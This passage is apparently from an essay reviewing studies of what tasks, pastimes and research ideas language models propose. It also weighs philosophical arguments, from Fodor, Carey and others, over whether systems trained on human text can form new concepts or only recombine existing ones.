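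Researchers in this area often aim to improve training, and value new goals mainly as a means to that. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), *Eurekaverse* uses a language model to write progressively harder environments, from which a robot learns parkour skills that work in the real world. A parkour curriculum can be useful without including a concept that nobody has had before.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives the goal generator more freedom. It adapts OMNI-EPIC's loop to test language models instead of robots. One model, called the scientist, writes tasks and scoring rules in Python, and another, called the subject, attempts them. The archive starts with trivial tasks such as repeating a greeting.

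With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 tasks that passed the interestingness filter. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and interpreting legal texts. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of a sample of these tasks clear and valid. At the end, the filter was still accepting about 20% of new proposals, so the system had not run out of tasks that GPT-4o classified as new.

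But when Lu and colleagues repeated the process with different random seeds, the final collections of tasks were consistent. They see this as an advantage because it gives a stable picture of what the subject can do. It also suggests that thousands of rounds of building on its own archive did not lead GPT-4o to very different tasks from one run to the next. OMNI-EPIC's five runs did produce noticeably different tasks, but they were so short that each may have sampled only a small part of what its model would eventually propose.

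Changing the scientist had a larger effect. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing tasks for GPT-4o, the filter accepted 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. These covered most of the same topics but also included quantum-inspired biology and reasoning based on synaesthesia, the blending of the senses. Both scientists wrote their tasks in Python, so the programming language can't explain the difference. One of Claude's tasks was to design a language for a species that lives in the dark and perceives by echolocation. The task is imaginative, but people already knew about echolocation and had invented many languages. Lu and colleagues also note that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively.

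## What do language models propose when they may choose any task?

Language models that are free to choose any task tend to propose tasks that seem inventive individually but keep returning to a few themes. This tendency is hard to see in Voyager, LMA3 or OMNI-EPIC because their prompts, worlds and filters so strongly influenced their goals. Other researchers have studied models' proposals more directly, often by comparing them with people's.

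### Pastimes for a living room

Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 176 people to imagine being in a room and having to pass the time with the objects in it. Some saw a list of 32 living-room items, while others saw 25, without the most obviously entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Some lists included another person, and others had a mannequin instead. Each participant invented at least three pastimes, each with a goal and a way of keeping score, for a total of 575.

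GPT-4o then did the exercise twice, first with only the instructions and then with a participant's questionnaire results as well, including their personal values and style of thinking, to test whether it would propose the sort of thing that person might. A separate group of 75 people rated all the human pastimes and 176 of GPT-4o's from the second version, without knowing which came from GPT-4o.

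The raters found GPT-4o's pastimes more novel and more fun than people's. But 74% of the pastimes it invented in the second version were mental or artistic, such as playing music or writing. Only 5% involved relaxing or household activities, compared with 32% of people's. When the room contained another person, 24% of GPT-4o's pastimes had more than one player, compared with 58% of people's.

Giving GPT-4o the human participants' questionnaire results made little difference. Participants who valued openness to change invented pastimes that raters found more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not reproduce this pattern.

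GPT-4o's pastimes could be rated novel even though they were narrow as a set, because raters judged them one at a time. About 11% of its pastimes involved making music on a kalimba, a small thumb piano, compared with 1% of people's. Each rater saw 50 pastimes, of which about 12 on average came from GPT-4o, so a typical rater would have seen a kalimba pastime from GPT-4o only once or twice.

We can measure narrowness by the probability that two pastimes drawn at random share a theme. This is Σ p_i², where p_i is the share of pastimes with theme i. The theme that covers 74% of GPT-4o's pastimes contributes 0.74² ≈ 0.55, so two of them would share a theme more than half of the time. With three equally common themes, the probability would be 0.33. Rating each pastime on its own can't reveal this repetition, so an interestingness filter needs to compare each proposal with an archive.

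The ratings have a small flaw because they cover every pastime that people invented but only the first one GPT-4o produced for each profile. If first ideas are usually better or worse than later ones, the comparison is biased. The figures for themes don't have this problem, since they cover all the pastimes. A more serious limit is that Lu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so we don't know whether the best current models suggest the kalimba as often.

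### An agent alone with a computer

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent with even more freedom. It could run code, read and write files, and set its own tasks over many runs. Without instructions from a user, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. These are standard beginner programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common in training data.

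The agent also depended heavily on its prompt. It didn't look at the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice sensibly, but it didn't save the feedback, so the improvement soon disappeared. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its actions and their results.

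These observations were reported without counts and made with Qwen3-4B, which was small even in 2025, so they are weak evidence about larger models. The block-stacking agents in *Is this machine playing?* ran on a much newer model and also kept to a few activities, though they had little besides blocks to play with.

Nachkov and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is training. Developers train language models to solve tasks that someone else has set, and probably never train them to choose good tasks. If so, further training might help a lot, and the researchers plan to try it.

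### How do models combine ideas?

Choosing a task often involves combining familiar things, so it is useful to know how well models do this when they have to. In the comparison of 35 models and 75 people by Schapiro and colleagues, each problem was a random pair of things with no known connection, such as a blue whale and a mattress. There were three tasks:

- **Association** means linking the pair through a chain of facts. One model connected radio to the Milky Way through a hit song about Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*.
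- **Analogy** means finding parallel relationships and using them to invent something. Barnacles live on whales as dust mites live in mattresses, and people vacuum mattresses, so one model proposed a drone that grooms whales.
- **Blending** means finding an abstract description that fits both things, then inventing a concept that inherits features from each. From Adam Smith and bacteria, one model invented a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals.

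The table shows how often people and models found a valid connection.

| Task | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1% | 59.0% |
| Analogy | 32.9% | 53.4% |
| Blending | 12.8% | 43.4% |

The models did much better than the people, though the people were online volunteers rather than artists or scientists, and any problem a volunteer skipped counted as a failure.

When blending two concepts, the models had the most trouble finding a description that fit both. For photosynthesis and bread, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not leaves. Once the models had a valid shared description, they described a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time.

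This weakness matters because finding what different cases have in common is close to what Cao and Yang mean by creating a new primitive. But people were even worse at it, so this weakness can't be what separates human from machine creativity. The scoring is also imperfect, because three other language models judged the answers, and even when all three agreed, they matched human judgement only 75% of the time.

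Different models also tended to invent similar things. Schapiro and colleagues counted two inventions as overlapping if they came from different models working on the same pair and shared at least two properties. By this measure, about one in five of the 2,070 inventions overlapped with another. For the pair opera and documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and based their melodies on recorded speech.

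Overlap was more common for blends (37.3%) than for analogies (2.6%), and models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies. The exact rates depend on how similar two properties must be to count as the same. People asked to blend opera with documentary film might well think of archival footage too.

Models named people and places, such as Galileo and London, more often than people did, and connected them with relations like "wrote" and "studied by". People more often used everyday objects and feelings, with relations like "leads to" and "is inside". This difference fits GPT-4o's preference for writing and music over pillow fights. The evidence is also more recent, since the 35 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

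### Do models keep to the rules?

In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) studied combination on a smaller scale by asking for new words and phrases. They gave the same test to 24 students and 24 language models, counting some models more than once with different settings. The models included DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and the free version of Claude. One task was to invent a name for a person who relies completely on chatbots. Each student and model gave 48 answers, and an automatic tool scored them.

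The models scored slightly higher overall than the students, at 0.52 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dinu and colleagues then looked through the answers by hand and found that the models mostly followed the usual rules of word formation, with answers like "chatreliant" and "botdependent". When the models had to add "-ish" to a word, they usually chose an adjective or noun, while students also chose verbs, as in "scrollish". Students also combined words further apart in meaning, as in "braindeadman".

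Bending a rule sounds more like Boden's transformational creativity than following one does. However, this finding rests on a short manual inspection without counts. The students were also not native English speakers, so they may have broken some rules by accident. "Scrollish" breaks a rule of grammar without introducing a new concept, since anyone who knows "scroll" and "-ish" can roughly guess its meaning.

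Scoring answers one at a time can also miss originality. The student whose answers differed most from everyone else's, and who proposed "LLMoron" for the chatbot addict, ranked only in the middle of the students on the automatic score. On a separate measure of how much each participant differed from the others, people took 15 of the top 24 places. But the least distinctive participant was also a person, so the difference between the groups was modest. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with the latest models.

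### Do models' research ideas mostly combine existing ones?

A research idea is also a goal, and it can be compared with a large body of published papers. Cao and Yang claim that models' research ideas are narrow and mostly recombine existing ones, citing three studies from 2026. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence.

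Researchers collected 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They used a language model to summarise each paper's main idea and identify four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas into seven categories by why the research was worth doing and another seven by its method.

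Only 12.1% of the human ideas were mainly about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Chen and colleagues measured the overall difference with the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

Here P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. The result is the proportion of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. When ideas were categorized by the reason for doing the research, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human distribution, with a score of 0.348.

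Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They summarised each idea in one sentence and recorded its main verb. The verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People proposed replacing part of an existing method much more often than the models did (9.13% of ideas against 0.92%).

Letting Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek reason for longer before answering narrowed the range of ideas they proposed. The share of ideas about connecting lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek.

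As with the pastimes, individual ideas could be good. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly higher than the human ones for identifying a specific problem and avoiding generic language, but they were concentrated in fewer categories.

The design probably exaggerates the difference. Each model received a small group of papers and had to identify gaps across them, which encourages proposals that connect the papers. Chen and colleagues report that other wordings produced the same preference. But the models still started from a handful of related papers, while the human authors could draw on failed experiments and years of conversation. The summaries of the human ideas also came from a prompt that asked how each paper departed from earlier work, which would tend to make those ideas look less like combinations. I don't think these problems could easily explain a fourfold difference, but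 they make its size uncertain.

"Combining approaches" is also a narrower category than recombination as meant here. Replacing one component of a method with another existing component is recombination too, because it introduces no new concept. The result shows that models mostly use existing ideas in one way, while published researchers use them in several.

The other two studies that Cao and Yang cite reach similar conclusions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) had research agents generate ideas from shared starting papers in many fields, and concluded that the ideas were coherent but did little to expand what scientists explore. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to judge ideas that models had derived from their own papers. They found that models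 tended not to depart from or contradict existing work. They also found that simple automatic judges were a poor substitute for the scientists, which is a reason for some caution about studies that rely on such judges.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers from 2026. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 4 Scout matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches, which they hardly ever matched. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since approaches are more specific than problems and human papers also match one another less often on them. The DeepSeek agents still covered only a small share of the human papers' problems, and the Llama agents matched those problems about a third as often as human papers match one another's. A mismatch doesn't necessarily show a lack of originality, because an agent with a brilliant new approach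 would also fail to match any human paper.

### What about the newest models?

Tests of newer models mostly set the task in advance, so they show how models look for a method rather than what the models would choose to work on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one human technique, and the models could have found something original that worked less well.

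In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

Language models may propose a narrow range of tasks partly because they settle too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that committed too quickly to unpromising approaches. After seeing this in trial runs, the researchers required each agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing its paper, unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The agents still produced a few minor findings that interested the people who wrote the original papers.

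### A narrow sampler may have a wide space

A sample of proposals shows what a model is likely to suggest, which may be a small part of what it could suggest. If a model proposes some unusual kind of task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1% in 100 proposals (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) and about 95% in 30,000. A study of a few hundred pastimes would almost certainly miss it.

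In Wiggins's terms, narrowness is a property of T, the technique for finding ideas, rather than R, the rules that define which ideas are allowed. Changing the technique can therefore reduce it, as happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist in *Automated Capability Discovery*. Similarly, every pair in the blending test had a valid answer from at least one model, even though the average model failed more than half the time.

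This only partly helps someone building an autotelic agent. OMNI-EPIC's robot needed about an hour to learn each task, so it could not practically try 30,000 proposals to find one unusual task. The agent would need a quick way to recognise that task, and a filter based on human interests might reject it.

Some of the narrowness may also come from alignment, the training that makes models more helpful and agreeable after they have learned from text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite evidence that alignment reduces the diversity of models' concepts. Lu and colleagues suspect something similar, since people who rate answers are likely to prefer an entertaining pastime to "have a rest". Lu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o without this training, so the effect of alignment on the pastimes is unknown.

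Comparisons between models and people can be a little unfair, because they usually involve one model and many people. The 575 human pastimes came from 176 people with different homes, friends and hobbies, and the published papers came from thousands of research teams. One person inventing 575 pastimes would probably become repetitive too. The comparison is fairer when the model is meant to represent a whole culture, as ChatGPT was in LMA3.

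The greater variety of people's pastimes doesn't show that they invented new concepts, either. Their pastimes included a pillow fight and a guessing game called "Guess Who I Am", which they had presumably learned from other people. Someone who picked games at random from an encyclopaedia would have a wide range of pastimes without inventing any.

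## Must a system trained on human text only recombine?

Training on human text does not by itself stop a language model from producing new concepts, unless "recombination" also covers most of what scientists and mathematicians have done. This matters because there are two ways to explain why Voyager, LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC proposed such familiar goals. Their prompts, worlds and filters may have restricted them, in which case a better design could do more. Or perhaps no system of this kind could have gone further. The case for the second explanation is an argument with four premises:

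1. A goal generator samples from a fixed map, which takes the text so far and gives each possible next word a probability.
2. Developers fitted that map to human text, so its concepts are the ones in the text.
3. Composing concepts yields only combinations of them.
4. The interestingness filter and the success check come from the same source as the generator, so selecting among its proposals adds nothing.

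Therefore, every goal the system proposes is a recombination of human concepts.

### Who holds these premises?

Franceschelli and Musolesi come closest to defending the whole argument. They argue that an agent chooses an action the way a language model continues a sentence, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows the patterns it already has for that domain. They consider a possible exception in recent agents that write their own tools, since a new tool could in theory let an agent transform a whole field. But a language model writes the tool, so they expect it to fill a gap in the existing space rather than change the space.

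Their conclusion is narrower than the one above because they accept that agents can explore a conceptual space as well as combine ideas. They also make an exception for models that fine-tuning (further training) has moved away from the patterns in human text.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas and colleagues, November 2026) defends the first premise. It argues that current agents vary what they do and what they read, but don't improve any model of how their environment works. But its conclusion is about curiosity, and it doesn't claim that agents can only recombine.

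The boldest version comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They hold that anything a language model outputs is a recombination or interpolation of patterns in its training data. A task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon", meaning that the model can't do it reliably, if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the examples).
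- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't capture.
- It concerns something that first became known after the training data ends.

The evidence from Kimuya and colleagues is an experiment on a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They had a language model write scripts to generate plausible measurements, first from basic details of the circuit and then from a full description of the procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. The real data typically departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, because every instrument has some noise. The generated data departed from it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the sort of error a computer makes when it rounds numbers. With the full description, the script also put all the voltages in the wrong range.

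These mistakes are a good reason not to use such data in place of an experiment, but they are weak evidence for a limit on concepts. The near-perfect fit to Ohm's law suggests that the script calculated one quantity from the others and added no independent noise, which a person writing a quick simulation might also do. The task also didn't call for a new concept, since diodes, noise and Ohm's law are all in textbooks.

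### Does a fixed map limit what comes out of it?

The first premise is true of most language models in use. Their weights (the numbers that determine the map) stay the same between training runs. An agent can raise the temperature, search through several lines of reasoning or retrieve documents, but these only change how it samples from the map or what text it supplies as input. They don't change the map.

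A fixed rule can keep producing new results if its input keeps changing. Take the rule "write down the smallest whole number above 1 that isn't divisible by any number already on the list". Starting from an empty list, it gives 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on through all the primes, without repeating any. A goal generator with an archive is similar, because each new goal can change the next prompt.

The primes were implicit in the rule all along, but the behavior of anything that follows fixed laws is implicit in those laws too. As Rule and Piantadosi (2025) point out in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Alan Turing considered this puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules determine how it will respond to anything that could ever happen to it, so it may seem that the machine can't really learn. Turing dismissed the worry. If he was right, the first premise does little to limit novelty by itself, and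 the limit has to come from one of the other premises.

Language models can also learn from their prompts without changes to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments*, models had to work out hidden causal rules over a series of trials. They struggled at first, but improved across trials when the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations regularly. When the rules changed unexpectedly, some models could relearn them.

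Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning may be a real improvement in prediction. They deny that it amounts to curiosity, for which they list five commitments:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its prompt.
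- It decides for itself what to investigate. (Only "open-ended" curiosity requires this.)

In-context learning can satisfy the first two commitments but not, by itself, the third or fourth. Voyager's skill library lasts, but no part of Voyager scores predictions about how Minecraft will respond, so it can't choose tasks by what it would learn from them. MAGELLAN comes closer, since it favours goals on which the agent is improving. But it predicts only the agent's own success, and people supplied its goals.

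This definition of curiosity is useful, but it bears only indirectly on recombination. An agent could meet all five commitments while investigating only familiar concepts, and evolution produced wings without curiosity. The first four commitments don't require the weights to change. Amayuelas and colleagues say that WorldLLM meets these four by writing its hypotheses about the environment as ordinary sentences and revising them as it goes.

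Reinforcement learning challenges the first premise more directly because it changes the weights, and the reward can depend on what works rather than on what people have written. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that the weights usually change between episodes, too late for the agent to revise its predictions while it acts. The delay matters for curiosity, but a concept that a model learned between episodes would still be new.

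A better reply is that some training deliberately keeps the model close to human text. When developers train a model on human feedback, they commonly maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the model being trained, π, has moved from the original, π_ref. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

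The penalty discourages unusual responses but doesn't rule them out. The objective is highest when each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Suppose β is 0.05, and a response with an original probability of one in a million earns one point more than every other response. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, a model that maximized the objective would give that response 99.8% of the time. But the response can't be rewarded until the model produces it during training, which may take a million attempts.

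### Are a model's concepts the ones in its training text?

The second premise is doubtful because a model could learn a concept from human text that no human has. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so the model tends to keep any internal feature that improves its predictions, whether or not people have a word for it. Human text also includes tables of measurements, records of games and computer logs, which may contain regularities that nobody has noticed.

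That is only a possibility, and for our purposes a concept inside the network also has to influence a goal that the agent can state or write as code. But because it is possible, the second premise doesn't follow from the facts about training.

Kimuya and colleagues' first condition would fill this gap if models were confined to the convex hull of their training data, but almost every new input lies outside that hull when the data have many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* cites a result that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the hull is likely to contain a new point only if there are already more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions and 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ in 1,000.

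The same paper reports tests on real photographs, using a trained network that represents each image as 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Yet image-recognition systems work well on new photographs, so being outside the hull doesn't make a task impossible.

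The hull also doesn't separate recombinations from new concepts. Suppose we describe each goal by whether it involves a knife, a potato and a drawer, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. "Slice the potato with the knife" is (1, 1, 0) and "put the knife in the drawer" is (1, 0, 1). A goal that involves all three is (1, 1, 1). No weighted average of other goals can equal this, because an average of ones and zeros is 1 only if every number in it is 1. A recombination of three kitchen objects therefore lies outside the hull.

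Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text, does compute weighted averages. But as Kimuya and colleagues themselves describe, the next layer transforms the result nonlinearly, so the model's final output need not be an average of anything it has seen.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that new photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training set but much closer to it than random data would. This suggests a more plausible claim, that models may do well only near the hull. To use this claim against goal generators, we would need a measure of distance by which goals close to the hull require no new concept. Kimuya and colleagues don't provide one.

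### If composing concepts gives only combinations, can people learn new ones?

The third premise is true by definition, but many valuable human concepts are combinations too. Rule and Piantadosi give a simple example from a model of how children learn words:

LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

In other words, x lifts y when x causes y to go up. They also teach their readers the word *fierljeppen*, the name of a Dutch sport whose players try to vault as far as possible across a canal on a pivoting pole. Most readers won't have had the concept before, though they already knew every word of the explanation. Entropy, which physicists also defined in terms of older concepts, is a much more important example.

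The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about people. Suppose someone sees coloured shapes and has to work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. To succeed, she must form the hypothesis that daxes are small or red and check it against the examples. But to form that hypothesis, she must already be able to think "small or red". Fodor concluded that she has learned which of her existing concepts matches the word, and hasn't acquired a new one.

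A primitive concept, in Fodor's sense, is one that can't be defined in terms of others. It is hard to explain how someone could learn such a concept by testing hypotheses, because she couldn't state the right hypothesis unless she already had the concept. Fodor also thought that attempts to define everyday concepts nearly always fail, so most of these concepts must be primitive. It seemed to follow that nearly all of them are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. In 1981 he wrote of this conclusion, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he was arguing that people can't learn even a compound concept such as "green or triangular".

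Amayuelas and colleagues cite a theory that in-context learning is a kind of statistical inference, in which the model infers which concept from its training data best fits the prompt. Fodor described human learning in much the same way. On his account, evidence changes how probable each hypothesis is but never adds a new one. If this reasoning shows that models can't gain new concepts, we need a reason why it doesn't show the same about people.

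### How could anyone learn a new primitive?

The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) offers such a reason in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*. She agrees that most everyday concepts are primitive, but denies that all learning consists of testing hypotheses built from concepts the learner already has. She describes an easy route to new primitives and a hard one.

Indigo buntings show how the easy route works, although Carey thinks what they learn is probably closer to perception than to a concept. They migrate by the stars. A young bunting watches the night sky turn and remembers the stars around the centre of rotation, which tell it where north is. Birds raised in a planetarium whose sky turns around some other point later use that point as north. The bird has a mechanism that takes in a certain kind of experience and stores the result, without comparing hypotheses or building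 a definition.

Carey thinks people have a similar mechanism for kinds of object. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form the concept of "the same kind of thing as that". The animal's appearance helps her recognise others but doesn't define the kind, since she may later find that many kangaroos look different. The concept depends partly on the animal she saw.

Carey calls the hard route Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and her main example is counting. Infants can keep track of up to three objects exactly and can compare larger groups approximately, but neither ability lets them tell 10 from 11. Many American children can recite the number words soon after they turn two. At first this means no more to them than reciting "a, b, c". They learn what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four".

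Eventually, a child notices that when she counts three things, the last word she says is also her word for a group of three. She then sees an analogy between the next word in the counting list and a group with one more thing in it, and uses it to work out what the later number words mean. This takes about a year and a half to two years from when she learns to recite the list.

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that bootstrapping only brings into use a concept the child already had the potential to form. Carey replies that this claim is empty, because in this sense everyone has from birth every concept they will ever have. But she accepts that whole numbers can be defined from simpler ideas, such as "one" and "the next number". If young children turned out to have the logical tools to construct that definition, she would no longer claim that learning to count increases what they can express.

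A computer model shows that such a construction is possible. It learned to count to ten purely by combining concepts, after considering more than 11,000 hypotheses. Carey points out that its designers gave it powerful logical tools that nobody has shown small children have.

Counting is therefore a disputed example of a concept that meets the strong standard, which requires that nobody could define the concept from inherited concepts. The concept of a kangaroo is a better example because the learner relies on an animal she has met rather than on a definition. A model that has only read text can't form a concept this way, but an agent with a camera or a simulated body might.

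Language models may be better placed to follow the hard route. They learn words largely from how those words relate to other words, much like a child who knows only the order of the number list. But children learn that list from adults who can already count, so the concept is new only to the child. Proposing a goal that is new to humanity would require something closer to the deliberate bootstrapping that Carey attributes to scientists.

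Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor differently. They argue that human minds are probably Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any computation. If concepts are computations, then there is nothing left for people to become able to express, and it makes no sense to ask how learning could increase that power. The same would apply to a language model that can write and run Python. (The argument assumes that the mind is a computation, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that the experience of red is something more.)

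Real minds have limits, however. Suppose that someone can combine at most five symbols at once and needs a concept made of six primitives. She can't form it directly, but she can first learn two smaller concepts, each made of three of the primitives, then name them and combine the names. Rule and Piantadosi count this as learning a concept that she previously couldn't express. It is also a small example of Cao and Yang's feasibility condition, since the reusable concepts made the larger one feasible to form.

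### Do people do anything other than recombine?

The parity objection is that people also recombine, so we can't hold recombination against language models. The idea that people recombine has a long history. David Hume thought the imagination takes ideas apart and reassembles the pieces into things like unicorns and dragons. The linguist Ray Jackendoff held that learning can only create new combinations of innate primitives.

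The four premises also apply to the physicists who developed the concept of entropy. Their brains followed fixed physical laws, and their concepts came from books, teachers and their own experience. They composed entropy out of concepts they already had, and the colleagues who judged their work had a similar education. By the same argument, entropy would seem to be a mere recombination.

If we accept this reasoning, entropy would also count as a recombination, and saying that language models can only recombine would hardly be a criticism. If we reject it, one of the premises must be false for physicists, and we need to check whether it is also false for models.

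The parity objection doesn't show that models are as creative as people, because even if both recombine, one may be much better at it. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, people and models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine things to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did not. Schapiro and colleagues found that newer models did much better than online volunteers at blending unrelated ideas, so people may no longer have much of an advantage at this kind of task.

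Unlike a language model trained only on text, the physicists could study real steam engines, which behaved as they did regardless of what anyone had written about them. The model has only what people wrote about such engines, including the mistakes, and can't build one to check. This difference matters mainly for the fourth premise.

### Can the world add what the text lacks?

The fourth premise fails for any system that tests its goals in a simulator or in the real world. People wrote the physics simulator that OMNI-EPIC uses, but they didn't work out everything that could happen in it. A robot's plan may fail in the simulator for a reason that none of the system's language models predicted.

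Selection can also add something even if the filter has no concepts of its own, because the goals it lets into the archive can lead to new ones.

Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, gives a mathematical account of when experience justifies a new concept. It represents an agent's concepts as a set of dimensions, S, and each experience as a point, u. The cost of using those concepts is

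L = Σ ‖u − Π_S u‖² + λ dim(S)

Here Π_S u is the part of the experience that the agent's concepts can describe, so the first term sums the squares of what they leave out. The second term adds λ for each dimension. A new dimension is worth including if it reduces the total.

For example, suppose the agent has the experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2), and has a concept for the first number in each but not for the second. Its concepts leave out the 4 and the 2, which gives a squared error of 16 + 4 = 20. A second dimension would remove this error, so it is worth adding if λ is less than 20. Amornbunchornvej proves that a dimension unrelated to anything the current concepts leave out is never worth adding. On this account, to gain a new dimension, an agent needs experiences that its current concepts describe badly in a consistent way.

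The account also allows an agent to imagine experiences, which creates a problem because a new dimension can become worthwhile even though the agent has learned nothing. Suppose that λ is 10 and a single experience leaves out a 2, for a penalty of 4. That isn't enough to justify a new dimension. But if the agent imagines the same experience twice more, the penalty rises to 12, which is enough. All the experiences also belong to a larger space that was fixed from the start, so Fodor could say that the new dimension was available all along. The mathematics helps explain when a concept is worth adopting, but not how an agent could get one that the larger space lacks.

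If new concepts come from experiences that don't fit the old ones, it matters whether agents pay attention to unexpected information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, 2026) tested this by hiding complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, the help text described a command that returned it. The table shows how often three models came across the solution and how often they opened, ran or called it.

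| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Opened, ran or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | over 90% | under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues used a language model to review runs in which two of the models saw the solution and didn't use it, and found no case of an agent rejecting the solution because it suspected a trap. The agents' written reasoning generally didn't mention the solution. They were able to understand it, since they used it and solved far more tasks when the researchers put it in the user's prompt instead.

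Several changes made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs when it reasoned for longer, up from 11%. Taking away a file-editing tool also helped, perhaps because agents had to look around more. But even the best combination of settings left most of the solutions unused, and three attempts to train the habit into a model failed.

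The three models were well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so current agents may be more attentive. The researchers also assigned the tasks, and an agent looking for something new to try might pay more attention to its surroundings. Even so, the results suggest that the fourth premise can be close to true in practice, because a system with access to a surprising environment can still behave as if it had only its training.

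Design choices can have the same effect, as with OMNI-EPIC's archive, which left out what the robot did.

### Which version of the argument survives?

Under the strong standard, the argument succeeds for any system that can only explain its goals in words, because explaining a concept in existing words defines it. This follows from the third premise alone, so it would apply equally to a model trained on something other than human text and to a person who had to explain every new idea in writing.

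An agent that can observe things might go beyond recombination by pointing, as Carey's kangaroo example suggests. It could set itself the goal of producing "another one of those" after seeing something it couldn't describe. The success check would then have to compare events with the original example rather than with a sentence. The four premises don't rule this out, though most of the systems described so far require each goal to be a sentence or a program.

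Under the weak standard, the argument fails as a proof because a combination of inherited concepts can count as novel. Entropy is one example, and the premises don't rule out a language model finding another. The convex-hull version fails under both standards because the hull leaves out ordinary recombinations as well as new concepts.

The remaining claim is that new concepts could be very rare, even if they are possible, because language models tend to propose what resembles their training text, filters favour what already interests people, and agents often ignore what they didn't expect to find. This is also the most defensible reading of Franceschelli and Musolesi, who make an exception for fine-tuned models and so already accept that the limit depends on training. One clear example of a new concept would refute the claim that such systems can only recombine, but it would not show that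 they often produce new concepts.

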